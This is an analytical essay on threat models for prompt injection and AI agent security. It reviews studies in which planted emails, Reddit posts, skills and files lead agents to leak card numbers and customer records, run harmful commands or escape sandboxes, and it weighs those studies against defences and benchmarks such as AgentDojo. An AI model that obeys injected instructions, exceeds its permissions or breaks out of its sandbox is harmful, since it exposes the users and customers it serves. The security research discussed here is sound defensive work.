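These figures probably overstate the danger to a real user. The attackers' goals were harmless, such as making a tutoring assistant record somebody's blood pressure, and a model might refuse a harmful action requested in the same way. Kurakin and colleagues reply that an attacker can assemble a harmful action from harmless steps. The researchers had also switched off the protections that Google runs outside the model. Finally, the attackers received partial credit for near misses, which a stranger emailing the shop would not.

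### The case for a realistic attacker

Researchers objected to assuming all-powerful attackers before there were AI agents. Much early research on attacking AI concerned image classifiers, and assumed that the attacker could change each picture only by an amount too small to see. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues objected that hardly any of these papers described a real situation in which an attacker would accept that limit. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Apruzzese and colleagues later made a similar complaint in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, whose title refers to the calculations that many academic attacks require.

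For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work on AI systems what outsiders could see, change or query, and compared the answers with what academic papers assume. The survey covered six attacks. Poisoning corrupts the training data, a backdoor plants a hidden trigger, and evasion uses crafted inputs to get wrong answers. The other three copy a model, find out whether a particular record was in its training data, or infer general facts about that data.

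All six were possible on some of the participants' systems, but research often assumed too strong an attacker. Most of the poisoning papers assumed control of 10 to 30 per cent of the training data, while 71.6 per cent of participants said outsiders had no access to theirs. Evasion attacks that require a copy of the model would have been possible on 4.1 per cent of the systems, compared with 34.6 per cent for attacks that only require sending inputs. The number of queries the papers allowed an attacker also differed from practice.

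| Queries open to outsiders | Participants' systems | Evasion papers needing that many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 0 |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.6% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.5% | 0 |

The mismatch is smaller than the table suggests. An attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on any system that allows more, as about 24 per cent of the systems did. Another 19 per cent of participants did not answer. Participants also described their own systems, so their answers leave out any route they had overlooked.

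Grosse and colleagues ran their survey in 2023 and did not invite people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about agents. Its findings were reassuring for builders mainly because access to the systems was restricted. Anyone can email a support inbox, so the shop's agent belongs with the systems that allow unlimited queries. The shop could limit how many emails the agent answers from one address, but Grosse and colleagues advise against basing a security assessment on a setting that someone can easily change.

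In the same study, participants who knew more about AI security did not give outsiders measurably less access. Business needs may well decide what customers can reach. If so, the same strangers could reach the support agent whether a security expert or the shop's naive developer built it.

### When an attack pays

Having access to a system doesn't mean that someone will attack it. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley asked why most internet users come to no harm in a typical year, even though many have poor security. They argued that a large-scale attack has to be profitable on average across all its targets, and that many attacks that would work on a particular person are not profitable on average. Grosse and colleagues similarly hold that people carry out an attack only if they expect to gain more than it costs them.

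Suppose an attacker spends F on developing an attack and c on each of N targets, succeeds with probability p, and gains g from each success. The expected profit is N(pg − c) − F. If a small shop's customer list sells for £50 and 2 per cent of attacks succeed, each target is worth £1 on average. An attacker who spends £5 worth of time tailoring each email loses £4 per shop, however many shops are vulnerable. If a language model does the tailoring for £0.05 per email, the attacker makes £0.95 per shop and recovers a development cost of £1,000 after about 1,050 shops.

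These prices are invented. In the first case, the shop relied on the attacker's time being too expensive for an attack on its customers' data, and it had no control over that expense. The argument also covers only attackers who want money and choose targets in bulk. A former employee with a grudge, or a rival who wants this shop's customer list, does not need the attack to be profitable across a thousand shops.

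Published experiments suggest that language models lower both costs. Ma and colleagues' attacker needed six rounds with a rented model, and the finished text was meant to work on many user requests. Kurakin and colleagues also tested three models that anyone can download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, as attackers. Within 150 attempts, these models succeeded on 85 to 91 per cent of the tasks against Gemini 3.6 Flash, but on no more than about 3 per cent against Gemini 4 Argon.

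Neither paper reports what real criminals spend, and an attack involves work that a model doesn't make easier, such as selling the stolen data without getting caught. Still, the results weaken the old argument that only researchers will go to the trouble of adapting an attack to its target. A builder who chooses a model with low resistance has to expect adaptive attacks from people with ordinary means. Such attacks remain difficult against the most resistant model for now, but Kurakin and colleagues found that attackers improve as the models they use improve.

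### First on the list, with few incidents

Records of actual harm seem to support the realistic side. On 4 August 2026, OWASP published a new ranking of the ten main risks of language model applications, with prompt injection first. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection would not have made the list if OWASP had ranked the risks by recorded incidents alone. For the second-ranked risk, the disclosure of sensitive information, practitioners' opinions and the incident record largely agreed.

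OWASP explains the low count of public exploits by saying that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This may be true of companies with security teams, but it cannot explain a low count among naive builders, who don't fight injection at all. If defence were the main reason, these builders' agents should be producing incidents regularly.

Injection attacks may be happening without anyone recording them. A shop would probably not notice the theft of its customer list, and a customer who later received a fraudulent phone call could not trace it to an email sent to the shop's support address. Anyone who did notice might report a leak of personal data, and the incident would then be counted as disclosure rather than injection. Few criminals may have tried these attacks, because stolen passwords and ordinary fraud still pay well enough. The public record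 is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

An incident count also leaves out how many attacks were tried. Ten known thefts would be far more alarming if attackers had tried twenty times than if they had tried a million times. To estimate the danger to a new agent, a builder would need to know how often similar agents receive hostile text and how often they follow it. Laboratory tests give rough figures for how often agents follow hostile text, but the incident record includes neither figure. The low count is therefore a reason to doubt that injection is already causing widespread known losses, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if somebody attacked an unprotected agent.

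### Matching the attacker to the decision

Much of the disagreement disappears once the threat model's purpose is clear. Someone who certifies a defence is vouching for it to people who will use it in settings the certifier has never seen, against attackers who can read the certificate. The certifier should therefore assume a worst-case attacker, who knows the design and adapts to it. Even if that attacker fails, the test doesn't prove the defence secure, as Nasr and colleagues point out, so the certificate should state how many attempts the attacker had and which model it used. Gemini 4 Argon's perfect score against weaker attackers would otherwise look like a permanent property of the model. The attacker's access should still be realistic. For example, a shop can't learn how well it is protected against attacks by email from a test that gives the attacker its database password.

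A developer with limited time should start by defending against the weakest attacker who can do serious damage. For the shop, that is anyone with an email account. Limiting the database tool to the customer's own orders works against both a novice and an expert running many agents, so the developer can make that change without first deciding how skilled the attacker is. Defenses against a supplier who tampers with the email tool can come later, because that attack requires a stronger attacker in a rarer position.

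Assuming a realistic attacker also lets us value imperfect defences properly, whereas they would count for nothing if we assumed the worst case. Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tried but still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks. A detector that stops most copied attacks is worth having if most attacks are copied.

An insurer or the shop's owner who wants to estimate losses needs to know the number of attacks as well as their strength. At the 0.2 per cent single-try success rate that Schneier quotes for Claude Opus 5, ten hostile emails a year would give about a 2 per cent chance of at least one success, and a thousand would give about 86 per cent, if the attempts were independent. Repeated attempts are usually less effective than that, but the range is still very wide, almost entirely because the number of hostile emails is unknown.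 Assuming the worst case would greatly overstate the average shop's losses, while extrapolating from recorded incidents would put them near zero. An estimate for the shop should therefore be a wide range, which the owner could narrow by saving and counting suspicious emails.

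## How does the builder's assumed competence decide which attacks count?

Limiting the shop's database tool to the customer's own orders stops both novice and expert attackers, if the developer writes the limit correctly and leaves no other route to the data. A threat model that assumes the developer has done this excludes attacks that exploit a mistake in the limit, even easy ones. Researchers' assumptions about the developer therefore affect which attacks they look for, whatever they assume about the attacker.

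### Four builders

An attack is in scope if it could succeed against an agent from the kind of builder the threat model assumes. The table below compares four kinds. The naive builder tests that the agent works and doesn't think about abuse. The competent but fallible builder takes the usual precautions but sometimes misses a case. The flawless builder makes no mistakes in the harness, the credentials or the policy, but still depends on other companies for the model and some of the tools. The malicious builder wants to exploit the agent's users.

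| Attack | Naive | Competent but fallible | Flawless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed interface | In: may have no login | In: one route may skip the login | Out: every route checks who is asking | In: may leave a private way in |
| Excess credentials | In: uses whatever credential works | In: an old or forgotten one may remain | Out: each tool has only what it needs | In: asks for more in order to misuse it |
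| Bugs in enforcement code | In: but there may be little such code | In: the code may miss a case | Out: there are none | In: a "bug" may be deliberate |
| Wrong policy | In: allows whatever made the tests pass | In: may overlook a side effect | Out: matches what the organisation wants | In: serves the builder |
| Prompt injection | In: little limits the damage | In: limited, unless another mistake helps | In: the model may still obey, within narrow permissions | In: though the builder can simply rewrite the prompt |
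| Planted backdoor | In: installs tools unchecked | In: a tool may change after review | In: a supplier may hide one too well to find | In: the builder may plant it |

Assuming a flawless builder rules out four of the six kinds of attack. Prompt injection remains because the builder can't change how the model processes text, and backdoors remain because no inspection is certain to find them. The attacks in scope are the same for a naive builder as for a fallible one, but a tester would look for them in different places. The tester might first try a naive builder's control panel without a password, while it makes more sense to look for the one command or tool that a fallible builder's protection misses.

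A naive developer built the shop's support agent, and a single email can make it send out every customer's records. Suppose instead that a more careful developer requires customers to log in and limits the database tool to their own orders. The developer later adds a second tool that finds parcels by tracking number, but forgets to apply the same limit. An attacker who logs in as an ordinary customer can then ask the agent about other people's parcels, perhaps by trying one tracking number after another. A threat model that assumes the developer's code is correct gives testers no reason to check the second tool.

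A flawless developer would have limited both tools and restricted replies to the logged-in customer. An injected instruction could still make the agent promise a refund that the shop doesn't owe, and a tampered email tool could still send copies of replies to the tool's supplier. The developer could reduce these risks, but neither attack requires a mistake in the developer's own work.

A malicious developer could ignore the agent and copy the order table directly. Limits on the agent's tools would not protect the customers, because the developer wrote those limits and can change them. The shop would have to keep the credential itself, give the developer invented records to work with, and pay somebody else to review the code. These steps would also help if the developer were naive, since a reviewer might notice the administrator's credential, but a small shop may not be willing to pay for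 them.

### When the builder is the attacker

In the shopping chatbot that Jiang and colleagues studied, the malicious developer's advantage was that nobody else saw the whole exchange. The customer couldn't see what the application sent to the model, and the model provider couldn't see what the customer had asked. By changing the system prompt, Jiang and colleagues made the chatbot favour a chosen product in 97 per cent of answers with GPT-3.5 and all answers with GPT-4. Without interference, the chatbot showed this bias in at most 2 per cent of answers.

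Their defence uses digital signatures, which let the customer and the model check where a message came from and whether anyone has altered it. The builder then no longer has to be trusted to pass messages on faithfully. But a signature can't stop a builder from copying what the customer typed, so it would do nothing about a stolen order table.

Builders of an agent's parts can be malicious too. In *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who can publish skills (instruction packages that extend an agent) under any name, change a skill after people have installed it, or take over an honest author's account. They cite a February 2026 campaign that compromised at least 1,184 skills in one marketplace to steal credentials. A person who installs such a skill is also helping to build the agent, so the same agent may have both a naive builder and a malicious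 one.

As with browser extensions, stopping a malicious builder takes different methods from helping a careless one. Safer tools help a careless builder, but a malicious one will avoid them, so protection has to come from people or programs that the malicious builder doesn't control.

### What published threat models leave out

Even papers that examine builders' mistakes usually exclude some of those mistakes. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) studies agents that run in the cloud. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the personal agent OpenClaw. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) tests OpenClaw and three similar agents. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a security layer between an agent and its model, tools and stored data. The table also includes Li and colleagues' threat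 model for comparison.

| Paper | Excludes flaws in | Reason | Mistakes still in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel | Virtual machines, programming interfaces, automated workflows | The study concerns how agents use these systems | Tools with too much authority |
| Li and colleagues | The harness, the host operating system | The study concerns the skills framework itself | Approving a skill once and for all |
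| Deng and colleagues | The harness's core, the operating system, the model's weights and servers | The study concerns untrusted outside content | Insecure settings |
| Pirch and colleagues | The web management interface, the first pairing with a user | Web security research covers the interface; a false pairing would defeat every later protection | Weak protection inside the harness |
| Zou and colleagues | Their own security layer, the operating system | The design's guarantees depend on them | An operator's overly generous policy |

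Excluding ordinary bugs can make a result more informative. Goel gave an agent running on GPT-5.1 five tools and ran it ten times in each of four scenarios. In one scenario, the agent used a shell in 40 per cent of runs for jobs that only needed to read or write files. In another, it followed instructions hidden in a project's files in 90 per cent of runs. In the other two, where it could reach secrets in its environment or run a script that sent them out, every run was unsafe. Ten runs are too few for exact rates, but the underlying systems worked as designed, so fixing bugs in the cloud service would not have prevented these outcomes.

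The papers also assume that some builders are more competent than others. Goel trusts whoever wrote the cloud systems, but not whoever decided which tools the agent should have. Deng and colleagues trust the programmers of OpenClaw's core, but list as a threat that users can switch off the sandbox and plugin signature checks. In the table of builders, the programmer is flawless and the user is naive. The assumption about the programmers is generous, since Pirch and colleagues count more than 100 published vulnerabilities in OpenClaw since its release in November 2025, 46 of them critical or of high severity, although they don't say how many were in its core.

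It can also be hard to tell whether a flaw falls under an exclusion. A skill can list the tools it may use, but Li and colleagues point out that the skills standard doesn't require a harness to enforce the list. Claude Code uses the list when it authorises a tool, while Anthropic's kit for building agents ignores it. Ignoring the list breaks no rule, so the problem counts as a weakness in the standard and stays in scope. If the standard required enforcement, the same behaviour would be a defect in the harness and out of scope, even though the user would be equally exposed.

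Zou and colleagues come closest to planning for a builder who makes mistakes. Their attacker may take advantage of "a benign but mistaken operator" who sets too permissive a policy. In their design, the developer declares the most that an agent may ever do, the operator grants some of it, and the security layer applies further limits to suit the situation. The agent gets only the permissions that appear in all three sets:

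S_effective = S_developer ∩ S_operator ∩ S_context

Suppose the shop's developer declares that the agent may read only the current customer's orders, and the shop then grants it every table by mistake. The agent can still read only that customer's orders, because the developer's set contains nothing else. But if the developer also declares every table, the intersection of the two sets removes nothing, and only the limits for the situation could protect the records. The design therefore works well when one person makes a mistake and the other has been careful, but less well in a small shop where the same naive developer fills in both sets.

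The guarantee also requires that the agent have no way around the security layer. An ordinary database password left in a file the agent can read would break it. Zou and colleagues leave closing such routes to whoever deploys the agent. Their threat model therefore allows for a builder who writes a bad policy but not for one who leaves a credential exposed, although a naive builder is likely to do both. They have also not yet had a computer check the proofs of their design's guarantees.

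### The management panel

Pirch and colleagues assume an attacker who knows an agent's source code and default configuration, including its file locations and tool names. They don't trust the model at all. But they exclude attacks through the web page where the owner manages the agent, even though they call such attacks feasible. SecurityScorecard found OpenClaw control panels of this kind open to the internet at tens of thousands of addresses.

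There is a good case that this division of labour is fair. Researchers have studied logins, sessions and forged requests for decades, and testing these again on an agent's panel would probably reveal little about agents. Pirch and colleagues wanted to know whether operating-system protections, such as isolating one program from another, could work for agents, and an open panel has no bearing on that question. They also state the exclusion and give a reason for it, as Anderson and Needham ask designers to do.

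The case against the exclusion is that web security research protects a panel only if somebody applies it, and a naive builder may not know the research exists. Pirch and colleagues themselves conclude that running these agents securely takes detailed knowledge and careful configuration. If people struggle with an agent's own settings, there is little reason to expect them to do better with the panel.

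An open panel also gives an attacker more when it controls an agent. Someone who gets into an ordinary website's panel may be able to change its pages, but with an agent's panel they may be able to use its mailbox, files and shell without injecting anything. Protections against hostile text don't stop this, because the instructions appear to come from the owner. Paperclip's flaws, for example, were familiar web problems, but they could let an attacker run commands.

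Web security specialists may not do the work left to them. Agent researchers may treat the panel as a web problem, while web researchers have no particular reason to look at OpenClaw. Teams within a company can leave prompt injection to each other in the same way.

Both answers can be right because they concern different uses of the paper. The exclusion doesn't weaken its findings about isolation and permissions. It matters when someone uses the same threat model to decide whether an agent is safe to install, because an agent could resist every message, skill, file and website in the study and still be open to anyone who finds its panel. A threat model for an agent that people install themselves should therefore include the panel, even if only by testing whether a stranger can log in.

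### Banks that planned for codebreakers

The designers of cash machines once made a similar assumption on a much larger scale. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) surveyed how bank systems had actually failed. Anderson interviewed former bank employees and criminals, analysed victims' statements and searched the published literature. He was advising customers who were suing British banks over withdrawals they said they had never made. According to his 2015 slides, *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail*, 2,000 people were suing 13 banks for £2 million.

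Banks had adopted encryption from the defence sector, along with a threat model in which technically sophisticated attackers would break the encryption or tamper with messages between the cash machine and the bank. Anderson published the evidence against this model in a later version of *Why Cryptosystems Fail*. Of hundreds of documented failures, only two involved such an attack. In one, a telephone engineer in Japan recorded card details and PINs from a phone line. In the other, technicians reprogrammed a communications device to approve every withdrawal at a machine where their accomplices were waiting.

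The main causes of disputed withdrawals were program errors, cards stolen from the post and theft by bank staff. Anderson's own bank could not send a card by recorded delivery because its system's designers had not foreseen the need. Staff at another branch of the bank, where nobody knew his wife, printed her a new PIN after seeing only her card and chequebook. One British bank gave every PIN a simple pattern so that machines could check PINs without contacting its computers. On its credit cards, for example, the first and last digits added up to the same number as the middle two. Thieves worked out that 4455 fitted the pattern for every card, so they could use stolen cards without knowing the PIN.

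Companies that sold encryption equipment made the problem worse by overestimating their customers' skills. IBM's products could encrypt data, but each bank had to design the system around them, and Anderson found that almost none could. Some security devices gave a warning when somebody appeared to be experimenting with the keys, but the banks' computers usually had no program to pass the warning on. Many banks didn't buy the devices. At least 1,000 American banks processed their own transactions, and salesmen told Anderson that only 300 processing centres had installed one by late 1990.

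European governments were meanwhile preparing to certify security products under a scheme called ITSEC. Anderson says the scheme assumed nearly error-free implementation and operation, and attackers as skilled as a government's codebreaking agency. This combines the flawless column in the table of builders with the strongest attacker. A product could pass such an evaluation and still fail in a bank that left the key where a contractor could copy it. At one bank, managers created a secret key on a contractor's laptop without realising that it was recording everything they typed. The contractor later used the recording to obtain the key that protected customers' PINs.

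Anderson's evidence is limited because he was working for the customers, and because a skilled thief who left no trace would not appear among the documented failures. Good encryption may also have led thieves to look for something easier, in which case the low count of technical attacks partly reflects its success. But this can't be the whole explanation, because much of the encryption was bad. One network of more than 40 banks protected its PINs for five years with a cipher simple enough for a child to break, and none of its auditors or consultants pointed this out. The survey can't establish how rare skilled attacks were, but it shows that ordinary mistakes caused many losses that better encryption would not have prevented.

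For agents, this is a reason not to always assume a trusted harness and a correct policy. It doesn't establish what share of losses from agents will come from simple mistakes, because agents don't yet have a record comparable to that of cash machines. Banks had run cash machines for about two decades when Anderson studied them, and the court case exposed their failures.

### Attacks that survive good practice

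A threat model can also go wrong by assuming that every builder is naive. Reviewers who expect only simple mistakes will check for open panels, excessive credentials and missing approvals, and may stop once those are fixed. They will not look for attacks that work even on a carefully built agent.

Some attacks on cash machines would also have worked against a bank that had followed every procedure, because anyone who could read a magnetic card could copy it. One gang bought machines on credit, programmed one to record PINs and installed it in a shopping centre in Connecticut. In March 1994, criminals built an entire false bank branch in London and stole £250,000. Anderson saw no defence except replacing the cards with something harder to forge. He had also warned in 1993 that the threat could change suddenly. In many countries losses stayed low while organised crime ignored cash machines,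 then rose dramatically once it took an interest, so a threat model based only on earlier losses would have included these attacks too late.

Even agents built with security in mind can share a flaw that a checklist of simple mistakes would miss. Of the four agents Pirch and colleagues tested, IronClaw was designed with security as a main goal, and NemoClaw runs the whole of OpenClaw inside a sandbox. Yet all four put trusted and untrusted text into the same model input, where the output of one tool can influence how the agent uses the next. A user could configure NemoClaw perfectly and still have this problem. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call its own limited input, but they found no agent that did so.

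The skills framework can expose a careful user to attack in another way. A user may follow good practice and read every line of a skill before approving it. But according to Li and colleagues, the approval applies to the skill's name, not to the version the user read. If the author, or someone who has stolen the author's account, later changes the instructions, the new version keeps the old approval. Anyone using a threat model that covers only careless users would blame the victim for not reading the skill.

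Some attacks get past even a strong extra defence. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) assumes that the harness comes from a trusted vendor and works as intended, and it excludes attacks that don't go through the agent. Its defence intercepts each request that a tool makes to the operating system, such as deleting a file, and uses a second model to judge whether the request is necessary and safe. One test attack used a tool that checked a piece of code as advertised, but also deleted the file holding the system's group passwords. Nothing in the agent's conversation with the tool looked wrong, so two defences that read only the conversation let the attack through. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion and let the agent finish its work.

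In the researchers' test, 338 of the 340 attacks succeeded without any defence, and 36 succeeded with AgentBouncer. If a threat model covered only naive builders, the analysis would end once the defence was installed, and those 36 attacks would go unexamined. The protection also depends on the set-up. The researchers ran the tools in a separate container, from which an attacker couldn't switch AgentBouncer off. On a developer's own computer, the builder would have to write rules to prevent that, so a careless installation could allow some of the attacks that failed in the test.

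A tester can avoid both errors by testing an agent twice, first as its builder left it and again after correcting the known mistakes. The first test of the shop's agent would find that one email can extract every customer's records. After the developer had limited the database tool, the second would find that an email can still make the agent promise a refund. The developer might think the work was done if the tester ran only the first test, and a tester who ran only the second would miss that the agent customers actually use is exposing their addresses.

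## What do successful attacks on undefended agents prove?

Suppose a tester extracts every customer's records from the shop's undefended support agent with one email. The developer could object that this proves little, because the attack doesn't show what would happen to a defended agent. A paper that breaks an undefended agent and presents the result as a finding about agents in general is open to the same objection.

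A successful attack on an undefended agent does not show that the attack would work on a defended one. For example, an email that makes the agent read the whole order table fails once the database tool returns only the sender's own orders. But the attack can still support more modest claims. If the agent ran with default settings, the attack shows that those defaults are unsafe. It also puts an upper limit on the skill an attacker needs. If someone who knows nothing about machine learning succeeds with a handwritten paragraph, the attack requires no more skill than that.

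A successful attack can't show how common a flaw is, even if it works a hundred times on the same agent. To measure that, researchers have to sample the software people use, as Carlini and colleagues did when they included 50 randomly chosen Chrome extensions in their review.

### Handwritten attacks on commercial agents

In *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) set out to show how little skill an attacker needed. They attacked two commercial agents that browse the web for a user (Anthropic's Computer Use and MultiOn) and two research agents (ChemCrow and PaperQA). They wrote the attacks by hand, without machine learning and without knowing how the commercial agents worked internally.

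In the web attacks, an agent searching for a product finds the attacker's post on Reddit. The agent follows the post to the attacker's website, where it reads further instructions. The researchers advertised an invented refrigerator so that real shoppers would not come across the post.

| Agent | Attacker's aim | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Use | Get the user's card number and address | 10 of 10 |
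| Computer Use, given the malicious link directly | The same | 0 of 10 |
| Computer Use | Have it download and run a file from a suspicious site | 10 of 10 |
| Computer Use | Have it email the user's parent asking for money or card details | 10 of 10 |
| PaperQA | Have it retrieve a planted document as the best recipe for a chemical | 100 of 100 |

MultiOn went offline before the researchers could count its failures. The counts for Computer Use start after the agent has reached the attacker's post, so they don't measure how often an ordinary search would lead there. Ten successes in ten trials are also compatible with a true rate as low as about 74 per cent. The researchers had put the card number and email login in the agent's system prompt. A naive builder might do the same, but the results are weaker evidence about agents that hold no such secrets.

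The researchers attribute the difference between ten successes and none to the agent's trust in Reddit. But the Reddit post also included an instruction to complete the user's request on the malicious site, and the bare link did not, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the platform from that of the instruction. It does show that even this agent had some resistance, since it withheld the card number when given only the link.

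The success rates are now out of date. Computer Use came out in October 2024, and newer models resist such attacks much better, as Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 showed. The study is still good evidence that companies were selling agents that an unskilled attacker could turn against their users, but it can't show that a handwritten paragraph would still work against the best current models.

The PaperQA result may be less dated, because the planted document made a false claim about a recipe instead of giving an instruction. The paper's argument about output filters also still applies. A filter that checks only the agent's output can't distinguish entering a card number on a shop's payment page from entering the same number on a fraudster's.

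### Tools tested with their protections on

In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) tested twelve open-source agents that carry out penetration tests, in which a tester attacks a system to find its weaknesses. In their threat model, the attacker controls the system being tested and tries to take over the tester's computer. The attacker knows nothing about the tester or which agent is in use, and can change only their own system.

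The researchers began with each tool's default settings, then turned on any optional protection it offered, including guardrails, which are rules meant to block dangerous commands or forbidden targets. They also replaced default passwords. They ran a tool without a sandbox only if neither its documentation nor its code mentioned one, as with three tools. They assumed that the tester wiped the agent's working environment after every job, even where the tool's developers hadn't recommended it.

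This rule largely answers the straw-man charge. Anyone who calls the test unfair has to name a protection that the researchers should have used but didn't. The tools don't offer most of the remaining protections, so someone who merely installs a tool can't switch them on. A naive user would probably be less safe than the tested setup, since they might keep the default password or never enable the sandbox.

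The first step, running the attacker's code in the agent's working environment, succeeded in 176 of 180 runs (97.8 per cent) across six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the other four, the model refused to begin the penetration test. The researchers note that explicit injections mostly fail against modern models, so they used a deceptive file that the agents inspected and then ran. They rebuilt ten of the tools in a common framework for these runs, so the success rate is for close copies of the tools.

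In 11 of the 12 tools, the attacker could then steal secrets such as API keys for paid access to a model. In 10, the attacker gained some access to the tester's own computer. The attacker escaped the sandbox in seven of the nine tools that had one. The three tools without a sandbox could be discounted, because running code in their working environment already means running it on that computer. The paper's text reports full control of the computer in eight tools, although its summary table appears to list nine.

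Seven of the tools had guardrails that checked the commands the model proposed. None of these guardrails stopped an attacker who was already running code, because the attacker's commands no longer came from the model.

The objection has some force against the PentAGI result. PentAGI's example settings file gives programs inside the sandbox control of the software that runs the sandbox. The researchers' rule covered protections to switch on, but a careful user would have had to switch this setting off. The result is therefore weaker evidence about a well-configured PentAGI than about the default, unsafe configuration, which anyone who follows the published quick-start guide gets.

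All four researchers work for Cracken, which sells a security platform and might benefit from faults in free alternatives. They list the exact version of each tool, so others can check the findings. Penetration-testing agents are unusual because they explore hostile machines and often need broad permissions. The shop's agent has no reason to run a program that a customer sends, so the 97.8 per cent rate doesn't apply to it.

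### From tools to deployments

Even a fair test of twelve tools doesn't show how many installations are vulnerable, because some tools have far more users than others. Strix, the most popular of the twelve on GitHub, has about a third of their combined stars (users' bookmarks), and it is one of the two tools for which Pasquini and colleagues found no reliable route to the tester's computer. 83 per cent of the tools gave the attacker some access to that computer, but the figure falls to 66 per cent if each tool is weighted by its stars. Stars measure interest rather than use, so the weighted figure isn't an estimate of vulnerable installations either.

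Research on malicious skills illustrates the difference between how often an attack works and how often people encounter it. For *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,826 skills that each presented a harmful command as a required set-up step. The coding agent Gemini CLI ran the command, or stated that it would, in about 96 per cent of runs, and Qwen Code did so in 72 to 74 per cent. The two agents explicitly refused on safety grounds in only 2 per cent of all runs.

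The researchers measured those rates with both agents set to approve every action automatically, so nobody could reject a command before it ran. They also counted a stated intention as a success, which could overstate how many attacks would have been completed. Yang and colleagues regard their rates as a lower bound because they tried only one simple way of disguising the command. The rates may be a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve against these agents, but not against agents whose users review each command.

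The 96 per cent rate applies only to people who have already installed a malicious skill. A study of 98,380 published skills confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16 per cent. If a Gemini CLI user with automatic approval installed one of the 98,380 at random, the chance of a harmful command would be roughly 0.16 per cent times 96 per cent, or 1 in 650. Real users don't choose at random, and attackers imitate popular names, so the true chance could be much higher.

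### Measuring security and usefulness together

An agent that refuses every request is secure against injection but useless, so *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures both security and usefulness. The benchmark has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Pairing each task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 security cases. For example, a user might ask the agent to pay a bill while text planted in the data tells it to send money to the attacker.

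AgentDojo reports three rates:

- Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- Targeted attack success is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

Ordinary code checks the simulated accounts and messages to determine each outcome, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a model acting as judge.

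Reporting how well an agent does its ordinary tasks also helps to explain a low attack success rate. In the original results, models completed less than 66 per cent of the ordinary tasks, and attacks against the best-performing agents succeeded in less than 25 per cent of cases. More capable models tended to be easier to attack. The researchers suggest that weaker models often tried to follow injected instructions but failed to carry them out. A builder who looked only at attack success could therefore mistake an incapable agent for a secure one.

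Ma and colleagues also tested a more recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With no defence, its utility was 89.5 per cent and the fixed attacks succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time. Adding the detector PIGuard cut the fixed attacks' success to zero, but adaptive attacks still succeeded 8.2 per cent of the time, and utility fell to 54.4 per cent. PIGuard therefore looks like a poor trade-off, because the agent completes about 40 per cent fewer tasks and an attacker who adapts can still get through. Someone who saw only the result for fixed attacks would think that PIGuard had solved the problem.

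Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is easy to build a defence that stops one particular attack, and they designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add new attacks.

AgentDojo compares models and defences while keeping the rest of the builder's work the same. Its researchers wrote the tools themselves, so the tests also leave out mistakes such as an administrator's credential that somebody forgot to replace or a control panel without a password, and adding better attacks doesn't fill that gap.

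### Configuration and effort

The results above are easier to compare if we write the chance of a successful attack as S(c, e), where c is the configuration (everything the builder chose, including the model) and e is the attacker's effort in skill, time and computing power. The attacker's goal has to stay the same across comparisons.

More effort should not reduce S, because a strong attacker can always try a weak attacker's method first. So if a handwritten email usually succeeds against the naive configuration, S(naive, e) is also high for every greater effort. The straw-man objection is correct that this result implies nothing about S(hardened, e). Similarly, if a hardened agent withstands an expert, it should also withstand a novice, but this doesn't show that a carelessly built agent would withstand either.

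We can't rank configurations as easily, because adding a defence may not reduce S. In *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three existing defences and their own, HARD, which revises its rules automatically after each failure. In the part of the test shown here, the attacker was the user and typed the harmful request directly. The adaptive attacker rewrote the request after seeing how the agent responded.

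| Defence | Success with fixed requests | Success with adaptive requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 36.1% |
| OpenClaw Shield | 36.1% | 42.2% |
| SecureClaw | 66.3% | 41.0% |
| ClawKeeper | 63.9% | 30.1% |
| HARD | 12.1% | 26.5% |

Shield nearly halved the success rate of fixed requests, but adaptive requests succeeded slightly more often with Shield than with no defence. That increase may be due to chance, because the percentages fit a test of 83 tasks, in which case Shield allowed only five more successes than no defence. The paper gives some different figures in its text, such as 15.4 per cent for HARD against fixed requests.

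The row with no defence is odder, because adapting seems to have made the attacker much less successful. An attacker who could fall back on the fixed requests should do at least as well as those requests alone, so the two columns probably come from different tasks or requests. The table can show which defence did better against each attacker, but not how much adapting helped.

The product is also part of the configuration. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, tried four attacks on the November 2025 versions of seven coding and desktop tools. Each attack hid instructions in the description of an add-on. Cursor was vulnerable to all four, while Claude Desktop blocked three and partly resisted the fourth. Many of the blocks came from the model's refusals, not from checks in the product, so a builder who kept the product but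 changed the model could get a different result.

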